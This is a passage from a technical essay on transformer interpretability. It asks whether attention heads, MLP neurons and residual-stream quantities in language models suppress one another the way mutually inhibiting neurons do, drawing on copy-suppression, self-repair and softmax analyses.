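Ortu and colleagues tested prompts in which a false statement contradicts a fact the model learned in training, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. The difference built up in the later layers, mostly through attention.

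Two heads, one in each of the last two layers, supplied about 70% of the total opposing contribution. They attended to the false answer and each lowered its logit by about 1.1, but did little to raise the true one. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false answer by 5 raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. Removing both heads reduced that share to under 1%.

Three groups re-examined these results in 2025. Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed that the contest in GPT-2 takes place mainly in later layers and that a few specialised heads drive it. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 and in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model. They also found that, without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was correct for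 only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, although the original study was supposed to include only facts that the model knew.

After filtering the prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") and tested a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives true answers as a share of all answers that were either true or copied from the false statement.

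| Test | Share of true answers | After changing the specialised heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, repeated sentence | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-2, question | 50% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, repeated sentence | 15% | 22% |

Rewording the prompt did about as much as changing the heads. In Llama, the researchers couldn't find a small group of heads that controlled the outcome, either because control is spread across more heads or because their method of measuring pushes missed the group. The effect in GPT-2 also depended on the topic. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and most of those asked who made a product whose name begins with the maker's, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". On most other topics, the false answer still won most of the time after the heads were changed.

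These details affect which processes we should count as rivals. If the product's name contains its maker, the model can find the true answer in the prompt as well as in its memory. Wiegman and colleagues say the two heads regulate copying, suppressing it for the false answer and promoting it for the true one. Campregher and colleagues concluded that such heads suppress copying in general. In the question format, with the heads strengthened, the model gave an answer that was neither true nor copied on about 1,400 of 4,329 prompts. We would expect this if the heads mainly lower the copied token's score, so that the next-ranked token becomes the answer. Even the weaker criterion requires two processes that would each produce an answer of its own, and a process that suppresses copying doesn't clearly do so.

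Wiegman and colleagues also found that strengthening several of the factual heads at once had a synergistic effect on accuracy. Additive effects on the logits could produce this synergy without any interaction between the heads. Suppose the false answer leads by 3 logits and each of two changes reduces its lead by 2. Neither change alone alters the answer, but the two together do.

### Opposing layers in Llama-3-8B

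A more recent study, *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), measured effects that direct contributions to the logits leave out. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 300 questions, each with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. They set the output of one attention layer to zero, let the rest of the model recompute, and recorded how far the logits then favoured the passage's answer over another. They repeated this for all 32 attention layers.

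On 283 of the 300, at least one layer raised the margin for the preferred answer by more than 0.5 and at least one lowered it by more than 0.5. In one case, a passage stated that Kering owned the football club Arsenal, and the model answered "Kering", as the passage required. Layer 30 raised the margin for that answer by 1.8, while layer 1 lowered it by 6.8.

The count of 283 is less striking given that a question needs a large effect in only one of 32 layers in each direction to be included. If every layer independently had a one-in-ten chance of a large effect in each direction, about 280 of 300 questions would show both. Zhang and colleagues also found that the amount of opposition depends on the task. Large effects in both directions appeared together in 289 of 300 inputs for summarising posts, but in only 28 of 300 for writing positive film reviews. These counts aren't strictly comparable,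 since each task had its own scale and threshold.

Many layers helped the preferred answer on some questions and hurt it on others. Of the 32 layers, 23 had large effects in both directions on at least a tenth of the questions. Layer 14, for example, shifted the margin by about 1.1 on a typical question, but its average effect was only 0.07 because the positive and negative shifts nearly cancelled. It helped the preferred answer by more than 0.5 on 40% of questions and hurt it by more than 0.5 on 29%.

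The model recomputes everything after the silenced layer, so these effects include any change the layer causes in later ones. Layer 1's effect of 6.8 could be almost entirely indirect, since 30 more layers follow it. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't assume that the effects add up, but they recorded only the final margin, which is the shared output. They use "residual competition" to mean that there are opposing effects on the same input, which is the weaker criterion.

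### What the softmax adds

The two tokens in the earlier example have logits of 2 and 1 and probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If some component raises the second logit to 2, both probabilities become 0.5. The first token loses almost a third of its probability, although its logit hasn't changed.

For small changes, the size of this effect follows from the definition. The first probability is *p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) ÷ *T*, where *z*₁ is the token's logit and *T* is the total of all the exponentials. Raising *z*₂ by a small amount *d* increases *T* by a fraction *p*₂*d*, so *p*₁ shrinks by the same fraction:

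∂*p*₁/∂*z*₂ = −*p*₁*p*₂

With probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, this is about −0.2, so raising the second logit by 0.1 lowers the first token's probability by about 0.02. Swapping the tokens gives the same expression. One token's probability rises by as much as the other's falls, and the effect is largest when both probabilities are one half.

So far this resembles mutual inhibition, but when one logit rises, the softmax reduces every other token's probability by the same fraction, so the ratios among those tokens don't change. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities in a ratio of 2.7 to 1, however many other tokens there are. In the leaky competing accumulator, by contrast, inhibition turned inputs of 2 and 1 into activities of 1.25 and 0.25, a ratio of 5 to 1.

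The logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is the difference between their logits, *z*₁ − *z*₂. Wang and colleagues prove a related result, that raising a token's logit by some amount, with the others fixed, raises its log-odds by exactly that amount. Whether two contributions to the same logit appear to interact therefore depends on whether we measure their effect in probabilities or in log-odds.

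### The final rescaling step

The normalisation layer just before the unembedding can change the logits. In its simplest form, it divides the residual stream by its length, up to a constant. Suppose one head writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the logit of "Apple" is the first number after rescaling. The sum, (3, 4), has length 5, so the logit is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Without the second head, it would be 3 ÷ 3 = 1. The second head lowers the logit of "Apple" even though it writes nothing along that token's unembedding row.

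If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two numbers and *L* is the length, the first rescaled number changes with *x*₂ at a rate of −*x*₁*x*₂ ÷ *L*³, or about −0.1 here. This has the same form as the softmax's −*p*₁*p*₂, but *x*₂ can be negative. If the second head wrote −4 instead of 4, the logit of "Apple" would still be 0.6, and raising −4 towards zero would increase it. An output from the second head that is larger in magnitude therefore lowers the logit of "Apple", whichever token that output favours. The division shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so it can make the model less certain but cannot by itself change which token has the highest logit.

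These two steps may explain a puzzling result in the Forbidden Facts data. Wang and colleagues found that replacing several components together had a larger effect on the log-odds than the sum of the effects of replacing each one separately. The procedure held all the other outputs fixed, so the components could not have influenced one another, and the gap must have arisen in the rescaling or in the logits of the other tokens.

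The other tokens can produce such a gap on their own. Suppose a correct answer has two wrong alternatives, both at logit 0, and two heads each add 2 to the same alternative. One head alone lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 1.4, and both together lower it by 3.3, which is more than twice as much. The first addition has less effect because the alternative it raises starts with only half of the probability on wrong answers, whereas that alternative already has most of it when the second is added.

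### Attention as a fixed total

Each attention head has its own softmax. The head gives a score to every position it can attend to, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the information at those positions. One position can gain weight only if others lose it. The formula for the rate is the same as before, with weights in place of probabilities.

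Suppose the exponentiated score of a useful word is 20 and that of each background word is 1. With 80 background words, the useful word gets a weight of 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 0.2. With 380, it gets 20 ÷ (20 + 380), or 0.05, although its score is the same.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, looked for this dilution in four language models. They kept one supporting fact in the prompt and added up to about 4,000 tokens of background text. As the background grew, the fact received a smaller share of attention and the models' answers got worse on average. Individual background words became less likely to outrank the words of the fact, but their number grew so much that the fact still fell in the ranking.

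They also compared two ways of removing the positions with the lowest weights. One left the remaining weights unchanged. The other divided the remaining weights by their total so that they summed to 1 again, and this often preserved the model's predictions with far fewer positions. Suppose the removed positions held 30% of the weight and carried, on average, the same information as the rest. Removing them shrinks the head's output by 30%, and rescaling the remaining weights restores it completely. Normalisation produces this kind of release, in which the remaining weights rise even if the scores behind them don't change.

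Ortu and colleagues multiplied attention weights after the softmax, so the other weights did not change and the total was no longer fixed at 1. Multiplying a weight of 0.2 by 5 made it 1 and raised the total to 1.8. Multiplying the exponentiated score by 5 instead would have raised the weight only to 0.56 and lowered the combined weight of the other positions from 0.8 to 0.44. Their edit therefore increased one contribution without reducing the head's attention to other positions.

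The final softmax affects nothing else within the forward pass, but attention weights help determine what later components receive. When one position in a head gains weight, others lose it and contribute less to the head's output. This happens only within a head, because the weights of two heads in the same layer are normalised separately. Apart from this normalisation, some heads also read and counteract predictions that earlier components have already written.

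### Is normalisation the end of a competition?

Someone who thinks the softmax deserves to count as mutual inhibition can appeal to neuroscience. Morone, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization*, give the usual formula for a neuron's firing rate under normalisation:

rate of neuron *i* = *z*ᵢ² ÷ (*σ*² + sum of all *z*ⱼ²)

Here *z* is the input to a neuron and *σ* is a constant, about 0.1 in the part of the brain that first processes vision. Replacing the squares with exponentials and dropping *σ* gives the softmax.

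A circuit with feedback can reach the end point that the formula describes. *Oscillatory recurrent gated neural integrator circuits (ORGaNICs)* (Heeger and Mackey, 2019) proposes circuits in which the output neurons drive a second population, which reduces the feedback that keeps the outputs active. Morone and colleagues describe a version with two output neurons that are not directly connected. Each excites a single inhibitory neuron, which dampens both, much like the shared pool in Wang's model of decisions.

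If only the first neuron receives an input of 0.3, its rate settles at 0.09 ÷ 0.10 = 0.9. If the second neuron also receives 0.3, both settle at 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.47. Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, show that a larger circuit matches the formula exactly if each neuron's feedback amplifies only that neuron, and closely in the more realistic case they studied. They describe the neurons that share a total as competing, because the weakly driven ones are suppressed the most. On this view, a softmax directly computes the result that mutually inhibiting neurons would reach.

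But we can't tell from a result alone how a system arrived at it. Morone and colleagues list several other biological mechanisms that could produce normalisation, including synapses that weaken with use and inhibition that acts on a neuron's inputs before they arrive. Pal and colleagues likewise treat normalisation as a description of what neurons compute, which various mechanisms could carry out. We could also find the leaky competing accumulator's resting activities, 1.25 and 0.25, by solving two equations with pencil and paper, without any inhibition taking place.

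The release test distinguishes the inhibitory circuit from the softmax. If an experimenter silences the second neuron but keeps its input at 0.3, the inhibitory neuron loses half its drive and the first neuron returns from 0.47 to 0.9. This shows that the second neuron's activity was suppressing the first. Setting the second token's probability to zero after the softmax leaves the first at 0.73, because the logits don't respond to the probabilities. To raise the first probability, the experimenter has to lower the second logit, which is an input to the softmax.

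The three-neuron circuit and the leaky competing accumulator pass through intermediate states before they settle, and those states affect what happens next. Morone and colleagues found that when they strengthened the connections between output neurons and kept the input weak, the circuit settled very slowly and oscillated as it did so. A softmax has no intermediate states, so a token's loss of probability can't go on to weaken its effect on its rival. Always giving the same probabilities for the same logits doesn't by itself set a softmax apart, because the circuit settles at an attractor and an accumulator with a strong leak has only one to settle at.

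## Do parts of a transformer suppress each other's activity?

The two late heads that push down false answers in GPT-2 small also operate on ordinary text, where no facts are in dispute. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail what one of them does. This is head 10.7, meaning head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. Its output depends on what earlier components have written, so here one component's activity does affect another's.

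### A head that counteracts copying

Take the text "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 helps to complete it in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers copy a word from the text, so the residual stream at the last position comes to favour "love" as the next token.
2. Head 10.7 attends from the last position to the earlier "love".
3. The head adds a vector that points away from the unembedding row for "love", which lowers that token's logit.

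With the head in place, the model continues with "war". Without it, the model repeats "love".

The head's weights explain the second and third steps. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and gives a high score where they match. McDougall and colleagues gave head 10.7 a query made only of one token's unembedding row, as if the model were predicting only that token. For about 96% of the vocabulary, the highest score went to that token. For about 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

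To find out how much of the head's effect this accounts for, the researchers built a stripped-down version that could respond only to tokens in the text that the model was already predicting strongly, and could only lower those tokens' logits. They measured how far this version moved the model's output probabilities from their usual values, and how far replacing the head's output with its average moved them. If the replacement moved the probabilities by 0.100 and the stripped-down head moved them by only 0.023, the stripped-down head would preserve 77% of the original's effect. On a large sample of web text, the actual figure was 76.9%. This figure describes one head's direct effect on the output, not the share of copying that the model suppresses.

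The head's trigger is less clear. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated its attention using only the unembedding directions of the predicted tokens, they preserved 25% of its effect, or 61% after several refinements, so the head must also respond to something else that earlier components write. The larger Llama-2 models also have copy-suppressing heads, but these are weaker.

### Removing the copier

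Attention heads can suppress a token even when it is the correct answer. In a standard test sentence, John and Mary go to the store, and the text breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". Heads called name movers, most of them in layer 9, copy "John" to the output. Head 10.7 and its counterpart in the last layer, head 11.10, then attend to "John" and lower its logit, but not by enough to change the answer.

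McDougall and colleagues replaced what these two heads receive from the name movers with the name movers' output for other names. The two heads then attended almost equally to "John" and "Mary", so the suppression depends on the name movers' copying. The difference in attention was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

The name movers drive head 10.7, which works against them, so silencing them makes it less active. Under mutual inhibition, silencing them would make it more active. Silencing head 10.7 does not affect the name movers in layer 9, because they have already run. The head cancels part of their effect on the logit without lowering their activity. In the rope analogy, the head is a person who pulls back with 0.7 units of force for every unit the other person exerts, and stops pulling when the other does.

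The same study did find one head lowering another's activity, but both heads suppress copied tokens. When head 10.7 has already lowered the prediction of a copied token, head 11.10 has less to respond to and suppresses the token less. When the researchers cut all of head 10.7's effects on later components, the model's predictions got worse. Keeping only its effect on head 11.10 removed about half of that harm, but made little difference to how far the output probabilities moved.

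### What later parts do when an earlier one is missing

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can be nearly complete. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that in GPT-2 small the correct name's logit normally exceeds the other name's by 2.57, and that removing the three main name movers changes this difference by only 0.28. *The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token.

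Two kinds of head account for most of this repair. The copy-suppressing heads stop suppressing the correct name, and a group of backup heads, which contribute little in the intact model, begin to copy it. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the correct name's lead before and after removing the name movers. The two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change, which is their share of the self-repair on one task in one model.

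The backup heads nearly pass half of a release test. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name, and removing the name movers raises that attention. Gong and colleagues checked that this change matters by removing the name movers while keeping the outputs of the later heads they had identified at their usual values. The correct name's lead then fell sharply. But a backup head favours the same answer as the name mover that suppresses it.

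Self-repair is less consistent in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. They found that this compensation varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the contribution they had removed. The final rescaling step alone compensated for about 30% of a typical head's contribution.

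Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the effect to a few neurons in the last MLP layer that partly erase what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They count this as erasure only if the neuron responds to the head. If a third component drives both the head and the neuron, the two merely happen to oppose each other.

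Some heads also respond this way to their own output. When the researchers tripled the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium and added it to the head's input, the head's contribution shrank. This cannot happen in a normal forward pass, because a head's output reaches only later components.

### Opposition that grows with the signal

Removing a component only lets us compare the model with and without it. If a later neuron becomes more active after the removal, it may have switched on because something was missing, or it may have been opposing the component all along, in proportion to the component's strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) separated these possibilities in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by turning a signal down gradually.

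Researchers asked four models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whether short statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied these core neurons between the values they take on the two statements of a pair. At a dose of 1, a core neuron has its usual value; at 0, it pushes the model towards neither verdict; and at −1, it has its value for the opposite statement. At each dose, the researchers measured how much various later neurons and other small parts of the model contributed to the correct verdict.

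Most of the contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

With a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −1, for example, a neuron contributes −0.5 when the core signal is at full strength, 0.5 when it is absent and 1.5 when it is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts and found 68 with a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. The lines also predicted contributions at intermediate doses that the researchers had not used to fit them. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical of these models, because the researchers chose parts that raise or lower the logits of words for truth and falsehood.

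So the opposition is already present in the intact model, and it weakens as the signal weakens. This resembles the proportional inhibition in the leaky competing accumulator, but here the core neurons produce the opposition to themselves. A counterweight opposes whichever verdict the core signal supports. As the researchers removed the core signal and then reversed it to point to the wrong verdict, one counterweight in Gemma went from −2.1 to 3.9, which means it came to support the right verdict.

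Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to the final rescaling step, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Both figures could be right, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one narrow task and measured compensation differently.

### Changing where a later head attends

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examined an earlier stage of the name task. In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary", because John is the one giving. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called inhibition heads, reduce name mover 9.9's attention to "John". The researchers scored this as the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to "John".

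They split each inhibition head's weights into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. In three of the four heads, deleting the component that best matched what the name mover reads lowered the score by 7 to 14%. They also replaced a head's whole output with a vector along that component's direction. A vector pointing one way made the name mover avoid whichever name came first, and one pointing the opposite way made it avoid whichever came second. The signal therefore encodes a name's position in the list, not the name itself.

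This is a clear case of earlier components lowering a later one's response to a word. Part of the effect on "Mary" comes from normalisation, because any attention the name mover no longer gives to "John" must go to other words.

The table compares the cases so far by what happens when the earlier part is missing.

| Earlier part | Later part | Change in the later part | Do they oppose each other? |
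|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Copy-suppressing heads | Less active | Yes |
| Head 10.7 | Head 11.10 | More active | No, both lower the copied token |
| Name movers | Backup heads | More active | No, both raise the correct name |
| Core neurons | Counterweights | Less opposition | Yes |
| Inhibition heads | Name mover 9.9 | Attends more to the repeated name | Yes, over the repeated name |

All five pairs meet the first condition for mutual inhibition, because the parts in each pair have separate activities. The second condition requires one rival to lower the other's activity, and the inhibition heads and the name mover are the only opponents that meet it. No pair meets the third, because the later part cannot affect the earlier one. All five therefore fail the fourth as well, since a part that cannot affect its suppressor cannot suppress it less in return.

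### Does suppressing a copy favour another answer?

If head 10.7 promoted facts the model had memorised, it should not suppress a true statement in the prompt. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false statements in the prompts with true ones, so that the model only had to repeat them. They strengthened the heads that had favoured true answers. In GPT-2, the share of true answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. In the larger model Pythia 6.9B, the share also fell below 70% at the higher setting, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also".

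Results from the original prompts, which contain false statements, support the same conclusion. With the heads' attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject's name contained it, as in "Microsoft Office", but only 23% of the time otherwise. In 45% of the prompts where the name didn't contain the answer, the model gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Strengthening the heads mostly stopped the model from repeating the false word, and the model usually gave the true answer only when the subject's name supplied it.

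These results add to the earlier doubt about whether such heads favour an answer of their own. Copying would have to compete with whatever process retrieves the fact from memory, and Campregher and colleagues' experiment did not measure whether either process weakens the other.

Some heads are also hard to assign to a side. Head 24.5 in Pythia 6.9B favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search for the heads with the largest average effect would have missed it.

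Evidence from training fits the idea that suppression corrects copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked attention heads through the training of three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Copying a repeated name became harmful before the heads that counteract it developed. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, the main suppressing head gives about 93% of its attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name.

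A suppressing head doesn't have to respond to a copying head, however. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which copying and copy-suppressing heads attend to the same tokens in parallel, and neither receives the other's output. Silencing the copying head would leave the suppressing head just as active, so this is additive opposition. Someone who looked only at the heads' outputs could mistake it for the arrangement in GPT-2.

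### Opposing paths through late layers

Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, used a method that can sometimes tell these two arrangements apart. The prompts gave two people different or matching attributes, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and asked about one of the people. Shu found a direction in the middle layers that encodes how the two attributes are related, moved the model's state slightly along it, and measured how far the output shifted towards or away from that person's attribute.

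Shu traced the change's routes to the output by holding selected late components at the values they had produced before the change. The table shows the effect per unit of change, in thousandths, calculated from Shu's totals for each route.

| Components held fixed | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.4 | +5.2 |
| Late MLPs | −13.4 | +8.4 |
| Late attention layers | −0.8 | +1.6 |
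| Both | −0.7 | +4.2 |

In Llama, holding the MLPs fixed nearly doubles the effect, so they normally offset part of it. But when the attention layers are already fixed, fixing the MLPs as well makes almost no difference (−0.8 against −0.7). The offset therefore depends on one kind of component reacting to the other.

In Qwen, the MLPs reduce the effect by 3.2 when attention is free to respond (from 8.4 to 5.2) and by about 2.5 when attention is fixed (from 4.2 to 1.6). The two reductions are similar, as additive opposition would predict.

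Shu measured these effects at the output, so they don't show whether any component became less active. Even in Llama, later components react to earlier ones, not the reverse.

Shu also changed two attributes at once. In all 18 comparisons across GPT-2, Qwen and Llama, their joint effect differed more from the sum of their separate effects when both changes arrived at the same position in the text. This difference isn't evidence of suppression, because it can arise without either input weakening the other. If a neuron responds only to the part of its input above 1.5, two inputs of 1 have no effect separately but an effect of 0.5 together. Shu's measure gives the size of the difference but not its sign, so it can't distinguish inputs that weaken each other from inputs that reinforce each other.

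### A word's usual meaning beside an instructed one

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the Stroop task to language models. A prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The instructed answer is "forest", but the word's usual meaning suggests "hospital". A control prompt instead defines a neutral word, such as "class", as "forest". In one version of Gemma-2-2B, the log-probability of "forest" exceeded that of "hospital" by 16.8 in the control prompt but by only 8.0 when the word was "doctor".

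The usual meaning reduced the instructed answer's average lead in all 11 models. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, all but words redefined as their opposites, the reduction was larger when the model ordinarily preferred the usual answer more strongly. An instruction therefore doesn't erase the usual meaning. This is compatible with both additive opposition and mutual inhibition, because two contributions can coexist in a sum, and two units that inhibit each other can both stay active if their leak is strong enough.

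Another experiment redefined words as their opposites and tracked the logits of the usual and instructed answers separately in five small models. Copying internal activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions restored 92% to 106% of the instructed answer's lost lead. The usual answer's logit fell by 3.1 to 11.1. The instructed answer's logit rose in only one model, by 0.17, and fell in the other four.

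If the two meanings suppressed each other, we might expect weakening one to strengthen the other. When one of the three activations came from a different item, the usual answer's logit still fell by 5.3 to 13.7, but the instructed answer's logit also fell, by 7.7 to 16.9. This did not test whether weakening one meaning alone would release the other, because the copied activations affected both at once. Logits are also an awkward measure here, since lowering every token's logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

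### Features that are rarely active together

In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for competition inside Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Harshavardhan calls two features rivals if their activities are negatively correlated across prompts, and interprets such correlations as a sign that the features suppress one another.

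A negative correlation between two features does not show that one suppresses the other. Suppose half of 100 questions are about football and half about chemistry, and each topic has a feature that is on for every question about that topic and off for the rest. The two features have a correlation of −1. Yet silencing the football feature during a football question would not activate the chemistry feature, because nothing in the question is about chemistry.

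With this method, features in the same layer also cannot suppress each other directly, because the autoencoder computes each feature from the same vector without using the activity of the others. Harshavardhan found the strongest difference between uncertain and confident answers at layer 0. The study describes this layer as coming before any attention or MLP processing, so no component of the model could yet have suppressed anything.

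Harshavardhan then took 20 pairs of rival features and pushed the model's state towards one feature and away from the other. This changed the output for about 10 of the 50 prompts per pair (20%), compared with 7 (14%) for a random direction. The difference suggests that these directions affect the output somewhat more than random ones do. The experiment can't show that one feature lowers the other, because it pushed one up and the other down at the same time. A better test would raise one feature alone and measure the other in a later layer.

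Correlations can also mislead in the opposite direction. Head 10.7 responds to copying, so we expect it to be most active on prompts where the copying heads are most active. Its activity would then correlate positively with theirs, even though it counteracts them.

### Rivals that a graph of active features leaves out

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. A negative link means one feature inhibits another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known names inhibit features that lead the model to say it can't answer. The links run from earlier layers to later ones, so this inhibition is one-way.

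These graphs can miss inhibition when it silences a feature completely. Suppose a feature receives an input of 3 from the text and a rival subtracts 1. Its activity is 2, and the graph shows both the feature and the negative link. If the rival subtracts 5 instead, the total is −2, but activity cannot fall below zero, so the feature is inactive. A graph that includes only active features then leaves out both the feature and the link that silenced it. In the winner-take-all example, where the activities are 4 and 0, such a graph would show only the unit with activity 4 and no sign of competition.

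Gong and colleagues prove that a similar problem affects methods that score each component by its behaviour in the intact model. A silent backup and an irrelevant component can look identical until someone removes the part that keeps the backup silent. When they ranked GPT-2's heads by how likely they were to be backups, the best score based on the intact model placed a true backup above another head about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing each head's importance before and after removing the name-mover heads raised this to 94%. These backups supported the same output as the heads that were removed, but a suppressed head that supported a different output would be just as hard to find without first removing the component that suppressed it.

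## Can a single forward pass contain mutual inhibition?

None of the pairs of components in the previous section met the third condition for mutual inhibition, and no pair can meet it within a single forward pass of a transformer. A forward pass is a graph without cycles, so each component can influence only components that the model computes later. If head A lowers the activity of head B, the model must compute A before B, so B cannot lower A's activity in return.

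Two components in the same layer cannot inhibit each other either, so suppression between any two components is at most one-way. The heads in a layer all read the same residual stream, and none receives another's output. In most models, the MLP reads the stream after the heads in its layer have added to it, so they can affect the MLP but it cannot affect them. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) gives the equations for Pythia-410M, in which the heads and the MLP of a layer read the same state, so neither affects the other within that layer.

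### A recurrent network laid out in layers

The opposing argument starts from recurrent networks, such as the leaky competing accumulator, in which signals can return to the units they came from. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains that any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps has an equivalent feedforward network, in which signals travel one way. We build it by unrolling the recurrent network, which means making a copy of the network for each step and redirecting every connection to run from one copy to the next.

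Take the accumulator with inputs of 2 and 1, a leak of 1.5 and an inhibition of 0.5, and advance it without noise in steps of 0.5 units of time. At each step, a unit changes by half its current rate of change. Collecting the terms gives

next *y*₁ = 0.25 *y*₁ − 0.25 *y*₂ + 1

next *y*₂ = 0.25 *y*₂ − 0.25 *y*₁ + 0.5

If each step becomes a layer, the layers hold these values:

| Layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Change made by the layer |
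|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1, +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.375 | +0.125, −0.125 |
| 3 | 1.1875 | 0.3125 | +0.0625, −0.0625 |

The distance to the resting values of 1.25 and 0.25 halves with every layer. Unit 1's value of 1 at layer 1 lowers unit 2 by 0.25 at layer 2, and unit 2's value of 0.5 lowers unit 1 by 0.125. Each unit suppresses the other, but every connection runs from one layer to the next, so the graph has no cycle.

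The last column resembles what a transformer's layers add to the residual stream. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) describes a transformer layer as one step of the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation, which is also the method that produced the table.

A winner-take-all contest can also run within a few layers. With a leak of 0.5, an inhibition of 1.5 and a floor at zero, the two units' values go from (1, 0.5) in layer 1 to (1.375, 0.125) in layer 2 and (1.9375, 0) in layer 3, where unit 2 has lost. The neurons in an MLP can supply the floor, because their output is zero or close to it when their input is strongly negative. A transformer could therefore carry out this computation, but this doesn't show whether training has ever produced one that does.

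### Components or quantities

Both arguments are correct, but they are about different kinds of rivals. In the argument from the acyclic graph, the rivals are components, such as heads, each of which runs once at each position. In the argument from unrolling, they are quantities that exist at every layer. Mutual inhibition between these quantities requires each unit's value at one layer to lower the other's at a later layer. It doesn't require unit 1's value at layer 2 to affect unit 2's value at layer 1, which is impossible.

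We make the same choice when we describe a brain. A diagram of a decision in the brain has cycles because we treat each neuron as one thing that lasts. A neuron's firing at one instant can affect another neuron's firing only at later instants, so if we counted a neuron at each instant as a separate part, the diagram would have no cycles either, and the acyclic argument would rule out mutual inhibition there too.

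A number in the residual stream can meet the first condition, which requires a state that an observer could measure separately from the output. A defender of the acyclic argument can reply that a neuron is a lasting physical object, whereas a quantity in the residual stream is only a number that each layer passes on. This difference is real, but none of the four conditions requires a physical object.

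The choice also affects what researchers can find. In the unrolled accumulator, every layer updates both units, so no layer can be assigned to one side. A method that scores each layer by how far it shifts the result toward one answer would give layer 2 a score of 0.25 and layer 3 a score of 0.125, both toward unit 1's answer. These scores look like ordinary contributions to a sum, so researchers couldn't tell from them that the units were suppressing each other. Failing to find mutually inhibiting heads is therefore no evidence that quantities in the stream don't inhibit each other.

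### What persistence requires

A residual stream has thousands of dimensions and far more directions, so there are many variables to choose from. Some choices can make independent quantities appear to compete, as in the example of the two leaking buckets. Anyone who claims that two quantities in the stream inhibit each other therefore has to show that each remains the same quantity from layer to layer.

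Some persistence is built in, because a value stays in the stream until a component writes over it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 1,000 text samples through the model and recorded each of the 4,096 numbers in the stream at the last position, before every attention and MLP step. Across samples, the correlation between a number's value at one step and its value at the next was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and rose in later layers.

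Adding small updates is enough to produce such correlations. If each update is unrelated to the current value and has half its standard deviation, neighbouring steps have a correlation of about 0.89. After ten such steps, the correlation with the starting value falls to about 0.33. A quantity can therefore be highly correlated between neighbouring layers and still largely disappear a few layers later.

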